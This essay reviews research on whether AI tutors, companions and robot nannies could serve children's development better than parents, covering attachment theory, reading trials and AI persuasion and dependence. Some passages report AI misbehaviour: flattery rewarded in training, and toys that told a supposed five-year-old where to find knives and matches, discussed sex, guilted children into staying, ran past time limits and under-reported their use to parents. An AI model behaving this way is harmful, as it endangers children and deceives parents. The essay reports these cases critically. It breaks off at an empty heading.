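# Could AI tutors and companions serve human development better than parents? The evidence, and the risks of personalised persuasion and dependence

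## What parents, tutors and companions do for a person's development

AI tutors and AI companions are computer programs that talk with people, either to teach them or to keep them company. Most run on a large language model, which learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text and writes replies by predicting likely words. An AI tutor usually asks questions and gives hints before it gives answers, while an AI companion offers friendship, emotional support or romance. The line between these products is blurred because people also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for lessons and comfort. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, defines a companion chatbot by its design and marketing but finds the distinction of little use for policy. It cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that only 5% of people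 using AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

### The claim and its parts

Some people expect these systems to do much of the work of raising children, and to do it better than humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman predicts that, in a future with far more capable machines, a robot nanny would be better than the best human nanny alive. Simone and Malcolm Collins, entrepreneurs who had four children when they wrote *Why We're Surrounding Our Kids with AI*, want AI friends, tutors and therapists for their family now. They "actively favor AI companions over humans", except for siblings and in apprenticeship, dating and public life. Parents stay in charge in both accounts. In Shulman's, they decide what the nanny should aim at, including how far the child bonds with it, and the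 Collinses expect to help their children find spouses.

Whether a machine serves development better than a parent depends first on which outcome is being considered. The National Academies' *Parenting Matters* (2016), a review of research on parents of children up to age eight, names four fundamental outcomes: physical health and safety; emotional and behavioural competence, which includes coping with stress and accepting disappointment; social competence; and cognitive competence, meaning language, reading, mathematics and problem solving. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, in *The Goods of Parenting* (2014), add an aim that spans all four, which is that a parent should try to raise someone who can judge her own interests and act on that judgement. An AI system could help with one outcome and harm another. For example, a tutor that offers a hint whenever a child hesitates might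 help the child learn fractions faster but give the child less practice at being stuck. An early gain or loss in one outcome can also affect another later.

The answer depends as much on which human the AI is compared with. Shulman compares it with the best nanny in the world and with a typical one, but most children have neither. Their parents are attentive on some evenings and exhausted on others, and some parents are absent or harm them. A chatbot could be a poor substitute for an attentive parent and still be better than nobody when no parent is available. A neglected child also needs food and protection, which conversation cannot provide.

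AI could be used to add to human care or to replace it. Ying Xu, who studies AI and child development at Harvard, argues in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* for treating well-designed AI as an extra source of learning, since children often have no one free to answer their questions. Xu stops short of replacement because conversation builds relationships as well as passing on information. But AI intended as a supplement may still end up replacing people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, notes that the same use can supplement human contact, or crowd it out once the chatbot becomes easier to reach than other people.

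### What parents supply besides instruction

Brighouse and Swift imagine a society in which specialists in babies hand each child on to specialists in toddlers, who hand the child on to specialists in four-year-olds. Each specialist might know more about that age than any parent does, but Brighouse and Swift think the child would still lose something, because children need a relationship as well as expertise. Part of what they need is for the same person to stay with them as they grow up. The best-known scientific support for this view comes from attachment theory, which describes how a young child comes to use a particular carer as a source of safety.

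A parent's relationship with a child also involves love for that child in particular, from what Brighouse and Swift call "a real, emotionally available, person". Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early language, similarly says in a University of Chicago podcast that AI can simulate caring but does not lie awake worrying about a child. This is an argument about what the relationship is worth. It does not by itself show that a child would develop less well with well-simulated warmth, because a child could thrive on the simulation while being mistaken about whether anyone cares.

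Parents also teach by example, often without planning to. A child watches a parent lose patience and recover it, or hide a bad day. Parents impose discipline by locking away the bleach, refusing a third helping of ice cream and continuing to serve wholegrain pasta. A chatbot can advise a child against more ice cream but can't physically take it away. Parents also give a child a place among other people, through siblings, relatives and neighbours, and sometimes steer the child away from a destructive friendship. Brighouse and Swift argue that throughout, parents should be preparing the child to manage without them, by letting her fail when the consequences are minor and accepting that she may come to reject their values.

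Even a parent's mistakes may teach a child something. Suskind tells of Arthur, a boy who does not speak, whose mother kept misunderstanding him when he wanted water. He invented a throat-clearing sound for it, and she learned what it meant. Suskind thinks that being misunderstood and then resolving it taught Arthur that other people do not always understand and that he could find another way to reach them. This is one family's story, but it suggests a possible drawback of a partner that always understands at once.

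The National Academies link good outcomes for children to warmth, routines, shared reading, mild discipline, attention to health and safety, and "serve and return", in which an adult responds at once to what a child is attending to. They caution that much of this research is correlational and that most of it concerns mothers. Warm parents may also have more money or a quieter home, and they share genes with their children, so a correlation cannot show how much the warmth itself contributed. Trials of parent training give firmer evidence, though some measure only the parent and not the child. In one of these, first-time fathers reviewed videos of themselves playing with their babies. Two months after the programme, they showed more skill in supporting their child's thinking than fathers who had only discussed toys.

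An experiment on AI that lasts a few weeks can capture some of what parents do and miss the rest.

| What develops | What a parent does towards it | What a study of a few weeks can measure | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | Talks, reads aloud, answers questions | Test scores, new words, understanding of a story | Whether curiosity lasts |
| Emotional security | Comforts, and stays over the years | Mood, signs of stress in a session | Trust that builds up over a childhood |
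| Self-control | Sets limits, keeps routines | Persistence at one task | Habits in adolescence |
| Social skill | Brings the child among other people | Reported loneliness, time with friends | Friendships years later |
| Independent judgement | Allows choice, failure and dissent | Whether someone yields to a bad argument | Whether someone comes to run their own life |

Continuity and love are harder still to test, because researchers couldn't ethically assign children at random to spend ten years with either a parent or a machine. Even effects that are easy to measure can change with time. JCOTS describes a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months.

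### How one model becomes a tutor or a companion

Developers first train a model on text, after which it can continue almost any kind of writing. They then fine-tune it into a general assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that this stage has relied heavily on people's ratings of the model's answers, a method that can also reward flattery. Much of what turns the assistant into a tutor or an AI girlfriend comes afterwards.

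The quickest way to make a tutor or companion is to give a model written instructions with each conversation. OpenAI made a tutor this way in July 2025. According to its *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company worked with teachers and scientists on instructions telling ChatGPT to ask guiding questions, give hints and check understanding. Students could switch the mode off mid-conversation and get direct answers from the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI accepted that the method would produce some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models later. Elon Musk's company xAI used instructions for different purposes. According to MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More*, it told its chatbot Grok to be "COMMANDING and SMART" as a doctor and as a therapist, and the product's other characters included a possessive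 anime girlfriend.

An AI tutor or companion can store earlier conversations and draw on them when it writes a new reply, so a tutor can resume where a pupil went wrong last week and a companion can ask how an exam went. This is one form of personalisation, which means adapting a system's output to information it has stored or inferred about one user. Another form uses answers the user gives in advance, for instance in a questionnaire. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes memory as giving the relationship "a shared past", and cites earlier research which found that remembered details increase familiarity and encourage people to disclose more, while wrong or tactless recall damages trust. The stored information that makes good tutoring possible also shows what moves a particular person, which is why JCOTS lists heavy personalisation among the design features that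 may contribute to manipulation.

### Persuasion, manipulation and dependence

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A friend who shows you the bus timetable and the price of parking is trying to persuade you to leave the car at home. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, because it works only if the evidence holds up when you examine it.

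Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. The same friend manipulates you by sulking until you feel too guilty to drive. Philosophers don't agree on a definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness, which fits a misleading advertisement. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, people usually notice nagging and guilt trips, and most would still call them manipulative. Secrecy is therefore common in manipulation but not required. Akbulut and colleagues also separate the wrong done in the attempt from any harm that follows. Someone who tries to trick you and fails has still shown no respect for your reasoning.

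Children complicate this definition. Brighouse and Swift observe that parents routinely coerce their children or bend their wishes for the children's own good, and that anyone who treated a spouse that way would be failing as a spouse. Parents may do this because they have a duty to serve the child's interests, including the interest in becoming independent. A parent's permission to steer a child does not automatically extend to a machine.

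Dependence is needing or craving a system in a way that weakens one's own abilities or displaces other things of value. A man who can no longer write to his landlord without a chatbot, and who grows anxious when the service is down, is dependent on it. Someone who uses one all day to translate documents may not be. Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Researchers mostly measure dependence with questionnaires. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, includes the item "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and another about feeling uneasy without access to them. Such answers depend on what people notice about themselves, so a test taken without AI is a better way to find out whether a skill has faded. Young children depend on their parents for everything, but a good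 parent works to reduce that dependence, and it is reasonable to ask the same of a tutor.

### How to read a trial

Many studies of chatbots only record who uses them and how those people feel. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them so, or lonely people may have sought it out. A randomised controlled trial separates these explanations by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck.

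What a trial can show depends on its comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues had some participants talk with a model that argued for one side of a question and others read cards slanted the same way. This design can show what conversation with the model adds to slanted reading, but not whether a person arguing the same side would have done better. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people seek advice from a chatbot daily for five days, some from a personalised version and some from a plain one. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use, which the researchers could easily have mistaken for an effect of personalisation without the plain version.

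To compare results from different tests, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose pupils without help average 60 on a test with an SD of 10, so that about two thirds of them score between 50 and 70. If pupils with an AI tutor average 63, the effect is (63 − 60) / 10, or 0.3 SD, which puts the average tutored pupil ahead of about 62% of the untutored group. The effect also depends on the comparison group. If a third group had human tutors and averaged 65, the AI tutor's effect compared with that group would be −0.2 SD.

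The number of pupils in a trial also matters. With 50 pupils in each group, an observed effect of 0.3 SD is compatible with anything from slight harm to a gain of about 0.7 SD. With 500 in each group, the same result implies a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 SD. Even a large trial can mislead if it lasts only a few days, or if the company has since replaced the model that was tested.

Most of the large experiments enrolled adults, and their results may not hold for children. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences even between participants in Britain, the United States and India, and age may matter more. In Senate testimony quoted in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), the psychologist Mitchell Prinstein warned that early relationships with an algorithm built for engagement could leave children confused about what has feelings; small children commonly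 have trouble separating fantasy from reality. Suskind says that younger children more readily respond to a machine as a person. Xu reports that even four-year-olds recognise that AI does not look, talk or act like a human. Both can be true, since a child can know that a toy is a machine and still be comforted by it.

The effects of persuasion are also harder to evaluate in small children than in adults, and larger samples would not change that. When an experiment changes an adult's opinion, researchers can ask whether the new opinion fits the person's existing values. A small child has few settled values to compare it with, and whoever talks to the child helps to form them.

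## The argument for robot nannies and the evidence on attachment

Carl Shulman's case for robot nannies began as a response to an economic argument. Some people expect customers to keep paying for human waiters and carers after machines do the work better. Shulman recalled someone, perhaps the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, giving childcare as an example and saying there would never be robot nannies. In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he responded by asking what parents want from a nanny and whether a mature technology could provide it.

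### Shulman's argument

He first argues that a machine would always be available. Individual tutoring is one of the best-measured ways to improve results at school, so he infers that a child would gain from having someone's full attention at any hour. No human can work round the clock. One machine could stay with the child throughout, whereas with a team of hired carers, each change of shift would interrupt the relationship and lose some of what the last carer had learned about the child.

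Shulman expects a robot nanny to be better than the best human nanny because it would be funnier, understand the child more quickly, and draw on data from working with millions of other children. It would never abuse a child or get lazy when the parents were out of sight. Parents would set its goals, weighing safety against learning and the child's satisfaction. They would also control how far the child bonds with it, which raises ethical problems.

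If incomes are roughly equal, a parent has to work about an hour to pay for an hour of a human nanny's time. Shulman also thinks few parents would spend all day and night minding someone else's child to pay for worse care of their own, when a machine would look after their child for almost nothing.

The argument assumes mature AI and robotics, and Shulman says that the humanoid body he has in mind does not exist yet. It also assumes that the robot does what the parents meant. A nanny told to maximise a toddler's satisfaction could succeed by giving in to her, and one told to minimise danger could keep her off the climbing frame. Parents often discover what they want only when they see something going wrong. Shulman also draws more from the evidence on tutoring than it supports. That evidence comes from lessons of limited length, so it doesn't show that a baby benefits from stimulation all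 day.

### What home robots can do in late 2026

The humanoid NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, shows how far off such a nanny is. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gave its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and reported that human operators would at first control it remotely, which worries people who value their privacy. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Leaving a baby with NEO would in effect mean leaving the baby with a stranger on a video link. NEO's hands are nearly as flexible as human ones, but 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, put its battery life at about four hours and cited a *Wired* report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of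 the movements in its demonstration.

Robots sold for children mostly teach and amuse them. *机器人，离服务“一老一小”还有多远* (潘 and 赵, 2026), a Xinhua report from the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, describes one company's robots that could teach coding and English and play chess or hide-and-seek. Babu, a plush robot that greets children when they come home, costs around 10,000 yuan, and a product specialist at its maker admitted that some people wonder why they shouldn't buy a smart speaker for a few hundred. Engineers at the conference told the reporters that robots cannot yet look after old people who are unable to care for themselves, and mostly watch them and call for help. A baby needs much the same lifting, feeding and cleaning. Parents also cannot take physical safety for granted. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) responds to a video in which a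 humanoid robot accidentally kicked a child in the chest.

### How attachment works

The main scientific objection to robot nannies comes from attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed. According to the theory, when a baby cries, a sensitive carer notices, works out why and promptly does what is needed, such as feeding the baby if she is hungry or freeing her foot if it has caught in the blanket. After many such exchanges, the baby comes to expect that this person will be there and will help.

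That expectation affects what the child does even when the carer is doing nothing. A child who is confident of help can crawl off to examine something new and come back if it frightens her, which is why researchers call the carer a "secure base". The child also judges danger from the carer's face. In one experiment, ten-month-olds came to an apparent sheer drop covered with clear plastic. They crawled on if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked afraid.

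The process can go wrong with human carers too. A baby whose mother keeps misreading her, by playing with her when she is tired or feeding her when she wants to play, may learn to avoid her mother. A child whose carer responds unpredictably tends to become clingy. *Strange Carers* (Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt, 2010) distinguishes the bond from this sense of security, since a child can be deeply bonded to someone she cannot rely on. Her expectations come from experience and can differ from one carer to another. They tend to persist into early adulthood, but later experience can revise them.

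### The case against near-exclusive robot care

Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield applied this theory to robots in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010). They considered babies and children up to five, and machines they expected within 5 to 15 years, deliberately excluding superintelligent ones. They mainly feared regular or near-exclusive care by a robot. They thought occasional use by a securely attached child might do no more harm than a few hours of television.

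The Sharkeys had good evidence that children take to robots. When researchers put a small humanoid in a day care centre for five months, toddlers hugged and touched it more than they did a teddy bear. In another study, preschoolers said much the same things about a robot dog and a stuffed dog, but the researchers counted 184 instances of mistreatment of the stuffed dog and 39 of the robot. The Sharkeys accepted make-believe with robots, comparing it to a puppet show, but thought it became harmful deception when it drew a child into a false relationship or led parents to overestimate what the robot could do.

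But a robot that a child is fond of may still be a poor carer. The Sharkeys distinguish between responding at the right moment and responding in the right way. A robot that giggles when a child pats its head does only the first. To comfort a crying child properly, a carer has to know whether she has lost a toy or someone has hurt her, and may need to remember that her parents had a row the night before. The Sharkeys concluded that a child left with a robot she believed in would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and would more likely develop an attachment disorder. They based this forecast on research into human carers, as they had no studies of long-term robot care.

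Some of their reasoning is out of date. They doubted that anyone could write down rules to replace a carer's intuitions about how to guide a child, but language models don't work from hand-written rules, and a chatbot can readily suggest why a four-year-old might be upset after a row at home. But a baby can't tell a chatbot what happened. Whoever looks after her has to learn by watching and handling her, and has to be right about this particular baby as well as babies in general.

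The Sharkeys also drew on studies of children who had no stable carer. In one, children raised in Romanian institutions scored far below children raised in their own families on tests of intellectual ability. In another, orphans who had had almost no mothering showed less activity in several parts of the brain. These studies show how badly extreme neglect can damage a child. They are weaker evidence about robots, because the children also went without conversation and play, and a good robot might supply some of that.

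Harry Harlow's experiments on monkeys in the 1950s are more directly relevant. Baby monkeys raised in isolation clung to a cloth-covered dummy even when a wire one provided their food. They explored more bravely when the cloth dummy was present, as a child does with a secure base. Yet they grew up rocking themselves and behaving abnormally towards other monkeys, so a bond and some comfort were not enough for normal development. Monkeys did better when the dummy swung from the ceiling, and better still when they grew up with dogs, which react to what a monkey does even though they are no substitute for its mother. The Sharkeys accepted that a robot might be better than nothing in an orphanage like those in Romania, but worried that governments would then use the same argument to avoid paying for staff.

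Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children’s Brain Development*, put more weight on the carer's physical presence. Infants need touch, smell and eye contact, and current robots have no warm skin or heartbeat. They treat this as a limit of present machines that engineers might one day remove. They also warn against idealising parents, who get tired, fake cheerfulness and are sometimes violent, and they accept that a neutral robot could be preferable to a violent carer. They worry that a child used mainly to robots might find strong human emotions frightening and withdraw from them.

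### Two replies: television and the nurse

In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson agreed with the Sharkeys on many points but thought they had exaggerated the danger. She argued that no company wants to be liable for harm to children, so manufacturers will undersell their robots as toys or monitors and cover them in disclaimers. Parents will then use them much as they use television, to occupy a child while a responsible adult stays near enough to handle an emergency. The robots would change how much attention that adult could give to other things.

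Her forecast about marketing has held up only in part. Jones (2018), in *Concerning the Apperception of Robot-Assisted Childcare*, found that after the criticism of 2008 to 2010, manufacturers tended to drop the word "childcare" and call their products companions or home robots. The founder of the company behind iPal, a child-sized robot launched in 2016, recommended it for the few hours between the end of school and the parents' return from work. The company later removed a page about remote child monitoring from its English website, but the Chinese version stayed up for months longer. Calling a robot a companion makes its role as a babysitter less prominent, but it emphasises the relationship, and companies that sell robots this way are not underselling them. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes one such promise, not specific to children, that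 the robot "will love you unconditionally".

Bryson feared that a robot would respond too reliably, whereas the Sharkeys feared it would respond badly. Because people are less predictable than machines, some children might come to prefer the machine to their parents and friends. Such a child might not learn what Arthur, the boy who does not speak, learned from his mother's misunderstandings. Bryson also thought that a dependable companion might give some children stability and comfort, and she wanted researchers to investigate by studying people who already prefer computer opponents to human ones in online games.

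Petters and colleagues doubted that robots would manage as sole carers in the near term but thought they could be useful as assistants. They compared the parent to a doctor responsible for the whole plan of care, and the robot to a nurse who has some freedom within that plan and knows when to call the doctor back. A child might grow familiar with the robot and even go to it when upset, but they expected her attachment to centre on the parent, whose care would then matter more than the robot's. A parent who used the robot to be absent could still do harm. The Sharkeys quoted an online review, which they could not authenticate, from a mother who said that a talking Hello Kitty robot kept her 18-month-old "occupied for hours on end" while she worked. On Petters and colleagues' view, most of the harm in such a family would come from the child discovering that her mother was unavailable.

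They also expected the work to get harder for a robot as the child grew, because an older child needs explanations and help making sense of what has happened to her. Nearly the opposite has happened. In late 2026 a chatbot can explain things to a six-year-old at length, and no robot on the market can be trusted to change a nappy.

### A human being or a responsive partner

An experiment on foreign speech sounds is often taken to show that babies learn only from people, in which case even a very good robot would fail them. Young babies can distinguish the sounds of any language, but between six and twelve months they lose much of that ability for languages they don't hear. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) randomly assigned 32 nine-month-old American babies to two groups. Each group had twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, in which adults read to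 the babies and played with them, in Mandarin for one group and in English for the other. The researchers then played one Mandarin consonant repeatedly and checked whether the babies turned their heads when it changed to a similar one.

The Mandarin group averaged 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was about 1.2 standard deviations, and the Mandarin group did about as well as babies raised in Taiwan. Only 21 of the 32 babies finished, so the true difference could plausibly be from 2 to 16 percentage points. In a second experiment, 32 more babies got the same Mandarin speakers and materials on DVD, half with pictures and half with sound only. They heard about 50% more syllables than the babies in the live sessions but did no better than the English group.

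In a University of Washington press release, Kuhl said that babies could learn this way "only if the language is produced by a human". Humans also produced the language on the DVDs, but the live speakers were in the room and could react. They made eye contact and used the babies' names, and the babies followed their gaze to the toy they were talking about. The babies were also more attentive to the live speakers, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. Attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the babies who watched video were more attentive than those who only heard sound, but learned no more. Still, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a human presence from the effect of a partner who responds.

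Kuhl and colleagues cite songbird research that supports the idea that responsiveness helps learning. Blindfolded young zebra finches learn from a tutor if they can interact with it by pecking and grooming, and young birds learn recorded songs when they press a key to play them. But babies can learn some things without a partner. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes one-year-olds who regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms by listening to a CD at home, and babies of eight to ten months who regained sensitivity to faces of another race by watching daily videos.

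The failure of a DVD is poor evidence against a robot that responds to the baby. A better test would compare a responsive person with an equally responsive machine, and with a person in the room who ignores what the baby does. Trials of AI reading partners come closer to this, but they involve older children. Learning a consonant in a month is also very different from forming an attachment over years.

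### What would have to be true

Shulman and the Sharkeys are partly talking about different machines, so he could be right about a future robot even if they are right about every robot now on sale. For Shulman to be right about babies, their security would have to depend on how a carer behaves, not on whether the carer is human. The robot would have to interpret a particular baby's signals correctly day after day. It would also have to remain recognisably the same for years, through software updates and perhaps the failure of the company that made it, because a child does not treat the people she is attached to as interchangeable. Parents would also need a way to limit the bond without making the care worse. That may be difficult, because a child becomes attached to whoever reliably comforts her, and the obvious way to weaken the attachment is to comfort her less.

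The Sharkeys' warning would apply to Shulman's robot only if parents handed over most of the care, since the Sharkeys do not expect occasional use to do much harm. In addition, either children would have to need something no machine can provide, such as a carer who knows from experience what a grazed knee feels like, or machines would have to keep misreading babies while getting better at almost everything else. If parents keep most of the care, as Bryson and Petters and colleagues expect, a robot's effect on a child may depend mainly on whether her parents spend the time it frees with her.

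## Reading with a parent compared with reading with an AI

Reading a picture book aloud is easier to study than most of what parents do, because the words are on the page, a session takes about a quarter of an hour, and a researcher can question the child straight afterwards. Researchers have long recommended dialogic reading, in which the reader stops to ask questions and builds on the child's answers. If a story says that three bears have broken their mother's seashell, the reader might ask what the bears broke and expand the answer "shell" into "yes, their mother's blue seashell". Many parents don't do this, because they lack the time, assume that listening is enough, or don't speak the book's language well. An AI that asks questions could give some children a kind of reading they don't get from their parents.

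### A trial against parents

*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025), a trial by Xiao, Zou and colleagues in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*, compared an AI with parents. The researchers randomly assigned 67 children aged five to eight, who were learning English as a foreign language, to read an interactive e-book with either a parent or an AI partner based on a language model. According to a summary of the trial, Schooling Frontier's *A study of 67 children shows the answer*, the children lived in China and the AI spoke both Chinese and English. At each scene, the AI asked questions, such as what had just happened or why a character was sad, and gave hints to children who struggled. The parents had the same e-book without the AI.

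Children who read with the AI understood the story better than those who read with a parent, both immediately afterwards and in a delayed test. The two groups did about equally well at learning new words and retelling the story, although a trial with roughly 33 children in each group could easily miss a difference of 0.3 SD in either direction. During the reading, the AI group paid more visual attention and participated more actively, while the parent group showed more emotion and talked more about the story.

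The children who read with a parent talked more about the story but understood less of it, possibly because of what their parents asked them. Schooling Frontier reports that the parents had no training in dialogic reading and tended to focus on English vocabulary, asking what something was called or telling the child to repeat a word. The developers had built the AI to ask about the plot. The trial therefore compared two kinds of conversation as well as two partners, and the comprehension test favoured conversation about the plot. However, the AI sometimes failed to recognise children's speech or loaded slowly, which put it at a disadvantage.

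Parents may need only a little help to ask better questions. Yang, Xia and colleagues gave an English e-book to 107 parents in China and their children, aged three to seven. For 64 pairs, the e-book included prompts in English and Chinese for the parent and child to discuss. After two readings, these children understood the story better than the 43 whose e-book had no prompts.

### Separating the questions from the reader

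To find out whether the AI or its questions made the difference, researchers have to vary them separately. Ying Xu, who argues for AI as an extra source of learning, did this with a smart speaker before language models became common. Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, describe an experiment on 117 children aged three to six, which they ran with three other colleagues. Each child looked at a printed picture book about the three bears while either an adult or a Google Home Mini read it aloud. Half of the adults' sessions and half of the speaker's, roughly, included nine questions with feedback, and the adult and the speaker followed the same script. Afterwards the children took a comprehension test marked out of 23. Their average scores were:

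| Who read | With questions | Without questions | Gain from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 11.6 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 11.2 | 9.9 | 1.3 |

Each row of the table compares one reader with and without questions, and the last column gives the difference. Reading down a column compares the adult with the speaker. Children understood slightly more with the speaker than with the adult when both asked questions, and somewhat less when neither did. After adjusting for the children's age, vocabulary and experience with voice assistants, the researchers estimated that questions raised comprehension by 0.51 SD. Comprehension was 0.14 SD higher with the adult than with the speaker, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from about 0.4 SD in the adult's favour to 0.1 SD in the speaker's, so the experiment does not show that the two were equally good.

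The table also shows how an uneven comparison can mislead. Children scored 11.6 with a speaker that asked questions, 11.2 with an adult who asked the same questions, and 9.9 with an adult who asked none. If the researchers had tested only the first and last of these, they might have concluded that the machine was the better reader. The parents in China did talk with their children, so that trial was less uneven, but a difference in how the parents and the machine read could still partly explain its result.

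Both readers followed the same script, which made the comparison fair but removed some of what a parent might do best. The adults were trained experimenters who answered briefly when a child brought up something of her own and did not extend the conversation. A parent might have dropped the script to talk about the time the child broke something. An experimenter also stayed in the room while the speaker read, so the children were never alone with it.

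*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used the same two-by-two design with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, who were nearly six on average. The chatbot's questions helped the children understand the story and learn words about as much as a person's did. But children whose language was already stronger gained more in comprehension from the chatbot, which weakens the case for using chatbots to help children who have fallen behind. Xu's experiment was poorly suited to detect this difference because half of the children in it had vocabularies above the 83rd percentile for their age.

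Results may differ for older children. *Chatbot versus preservice teacher led reading in primary schools* compared a chatbot, trainee teachers and independent reading among 127 Chinese pupils. The chatbot improved overall comprehension about as much as the trainee teachers did, and its pupils scored higher on questions that required inference. In this study, the weaker readers gained most. However, they were reading plain text at school, and a pupil who reads poorly may still understand spoken questions well.

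### How children talk to a machine

*Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that compared a smart speaker with an adult as reading partners for 90 children aged three to six. The smart speaker sorted each answer into one of a few categories and chose a matching reply. The children understood the story about as well with either partner and answered questions with similar accuracy. They spoke more clearly to the smart speaker, but gave the adult longer and more relevant answers with more varied words. The differences grew when the questions required more thought.

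The gap has persisted with newer systems. *Comparing Children’s Verbal Engagement with an Interactive Media Character*, presented at an education conference in April 2026, covers 77 children aged four to seven who discussed a video with either an AI or a person. Those who talked with the AI answered as often, accurately and relevantly as those who talked with a person, but more briefly. Shorter answers could matter if children learn to explain themselves through practice, because they get less of it when an AI lets them give two-word answers. The difference could also shrink as AIs get better at prompting children to elaborate.

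In the two-by-two experiment, children made a remark about the story in 18% of five-second intervals when an adult asked questions, compared with 13% when the speaker did. They also went off topic more often with an adult. Xu and colleagues treat remarks such as "I want to have a snack" as a possible distraction, and children who made more of them understood the story less well. A parent might see some digressions as a good reason to read together, since she may learn from them what happened at nursery.

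In this experiment, children smiled and laughed about equally often with the adult and the speaker, whereas in the Chinese trial they showed more emotion with their parents. The adults in this experiment were not the children's parents, and they followed the machine's matter-of-fact script. This suggests that the extra emotion in the Chinese trial came from the relationship or from the freedom to talk naturally, rather than from human presence alone, although the two trials also differed in the children's ages and the language of the book. The AI's lead in visual attention is harder to interpret, because in Xu's experiment the time children spent looking at the book had almost no correlation with how well they understood it, and the researchers noticed children looking away when thinking hard about an answer.

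### Toys that can talk about anything

In the experiments with a smart speaker, researchers had chosen the book and written the questions. AI toys for young children offer much more open-ended conversation, often with no adult present. A typical one is a soft animal with a microphone and speaker that sends the child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. Nobody can check all the possible replies in advance, as Mattel could with Hello Barbie, a doll launched in 2015 that chose its answers from thousands of lines writers had prepared.

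Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested the new toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. They bought four, but one could not hold an internet connection. Adult researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and religion, in conversations of up to an hour. If a toy had an age setting, they set it to five.

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, did worst. Using its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. With a different model selected, it explained how to strike a match and blow it out "like a birthday candle". In long conversations it discussed sex explicitly and introduced ideas the researchers had not mentioned. Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that has no connection with xAI's chatbot, refused most of the dangerous questions. Miko 3, a small wheeled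 robot, also refused most of them, but it told a supposed five-year-old where to look for matches.

The length of a conversation mattered because safeguards can weaken as it goes on, which OpenAI has acknowledged. Miko 3 usually treated each request as a new conversation and did not retain what the user had just said. This probably made it less engaging, but also harder to lead gradually towards an unsuitable subject. A toy that remembers more may feel more like a friend but be harder to keep safe.

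The toys also responded differently when a researcher tried to stop playing. When asked how it would feel, Miko 3 said it "would feel very sad if you went away", and when a researcher wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had designed it to do that. Miko 3 also awarded "gems" for daily use and suggested activities that required a paid subscription. The researchers set a 30-minute daily limit in the parents' app, but the robot kept running past it. The app also reported only 19 minutes of use in a week when they had used the robot for more than an hour. Kumma, despite its explicit conversations, said only that it would be there whenever the user wanted to talk. A parent who checks a toy only for bad language could miss the ways it encourages a child to keep playing.

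Some answers were troubling only because a parent might have wanted to give her own, especially to a four-year-old who may have heard nothing else on the subject. When asked whether the Bible really happened, Miko 3 described it as "a mix of history and imagination". In tests for NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*, a toy from Miriat presented China's claim to Taiwan as "an established fact".

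These tests show what a toy can say, but not how often children hear it. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to phrase the sexual questions as they did, and the toys often gave different answers to the same question. The same problem affects a January 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews children's media. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that the assessment found more than a quarter of the toys' responses unsuitable for children. That proportion depends on what the testers asked, and would probably be lower for a conversation about dinosaurs.

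### How companies responded

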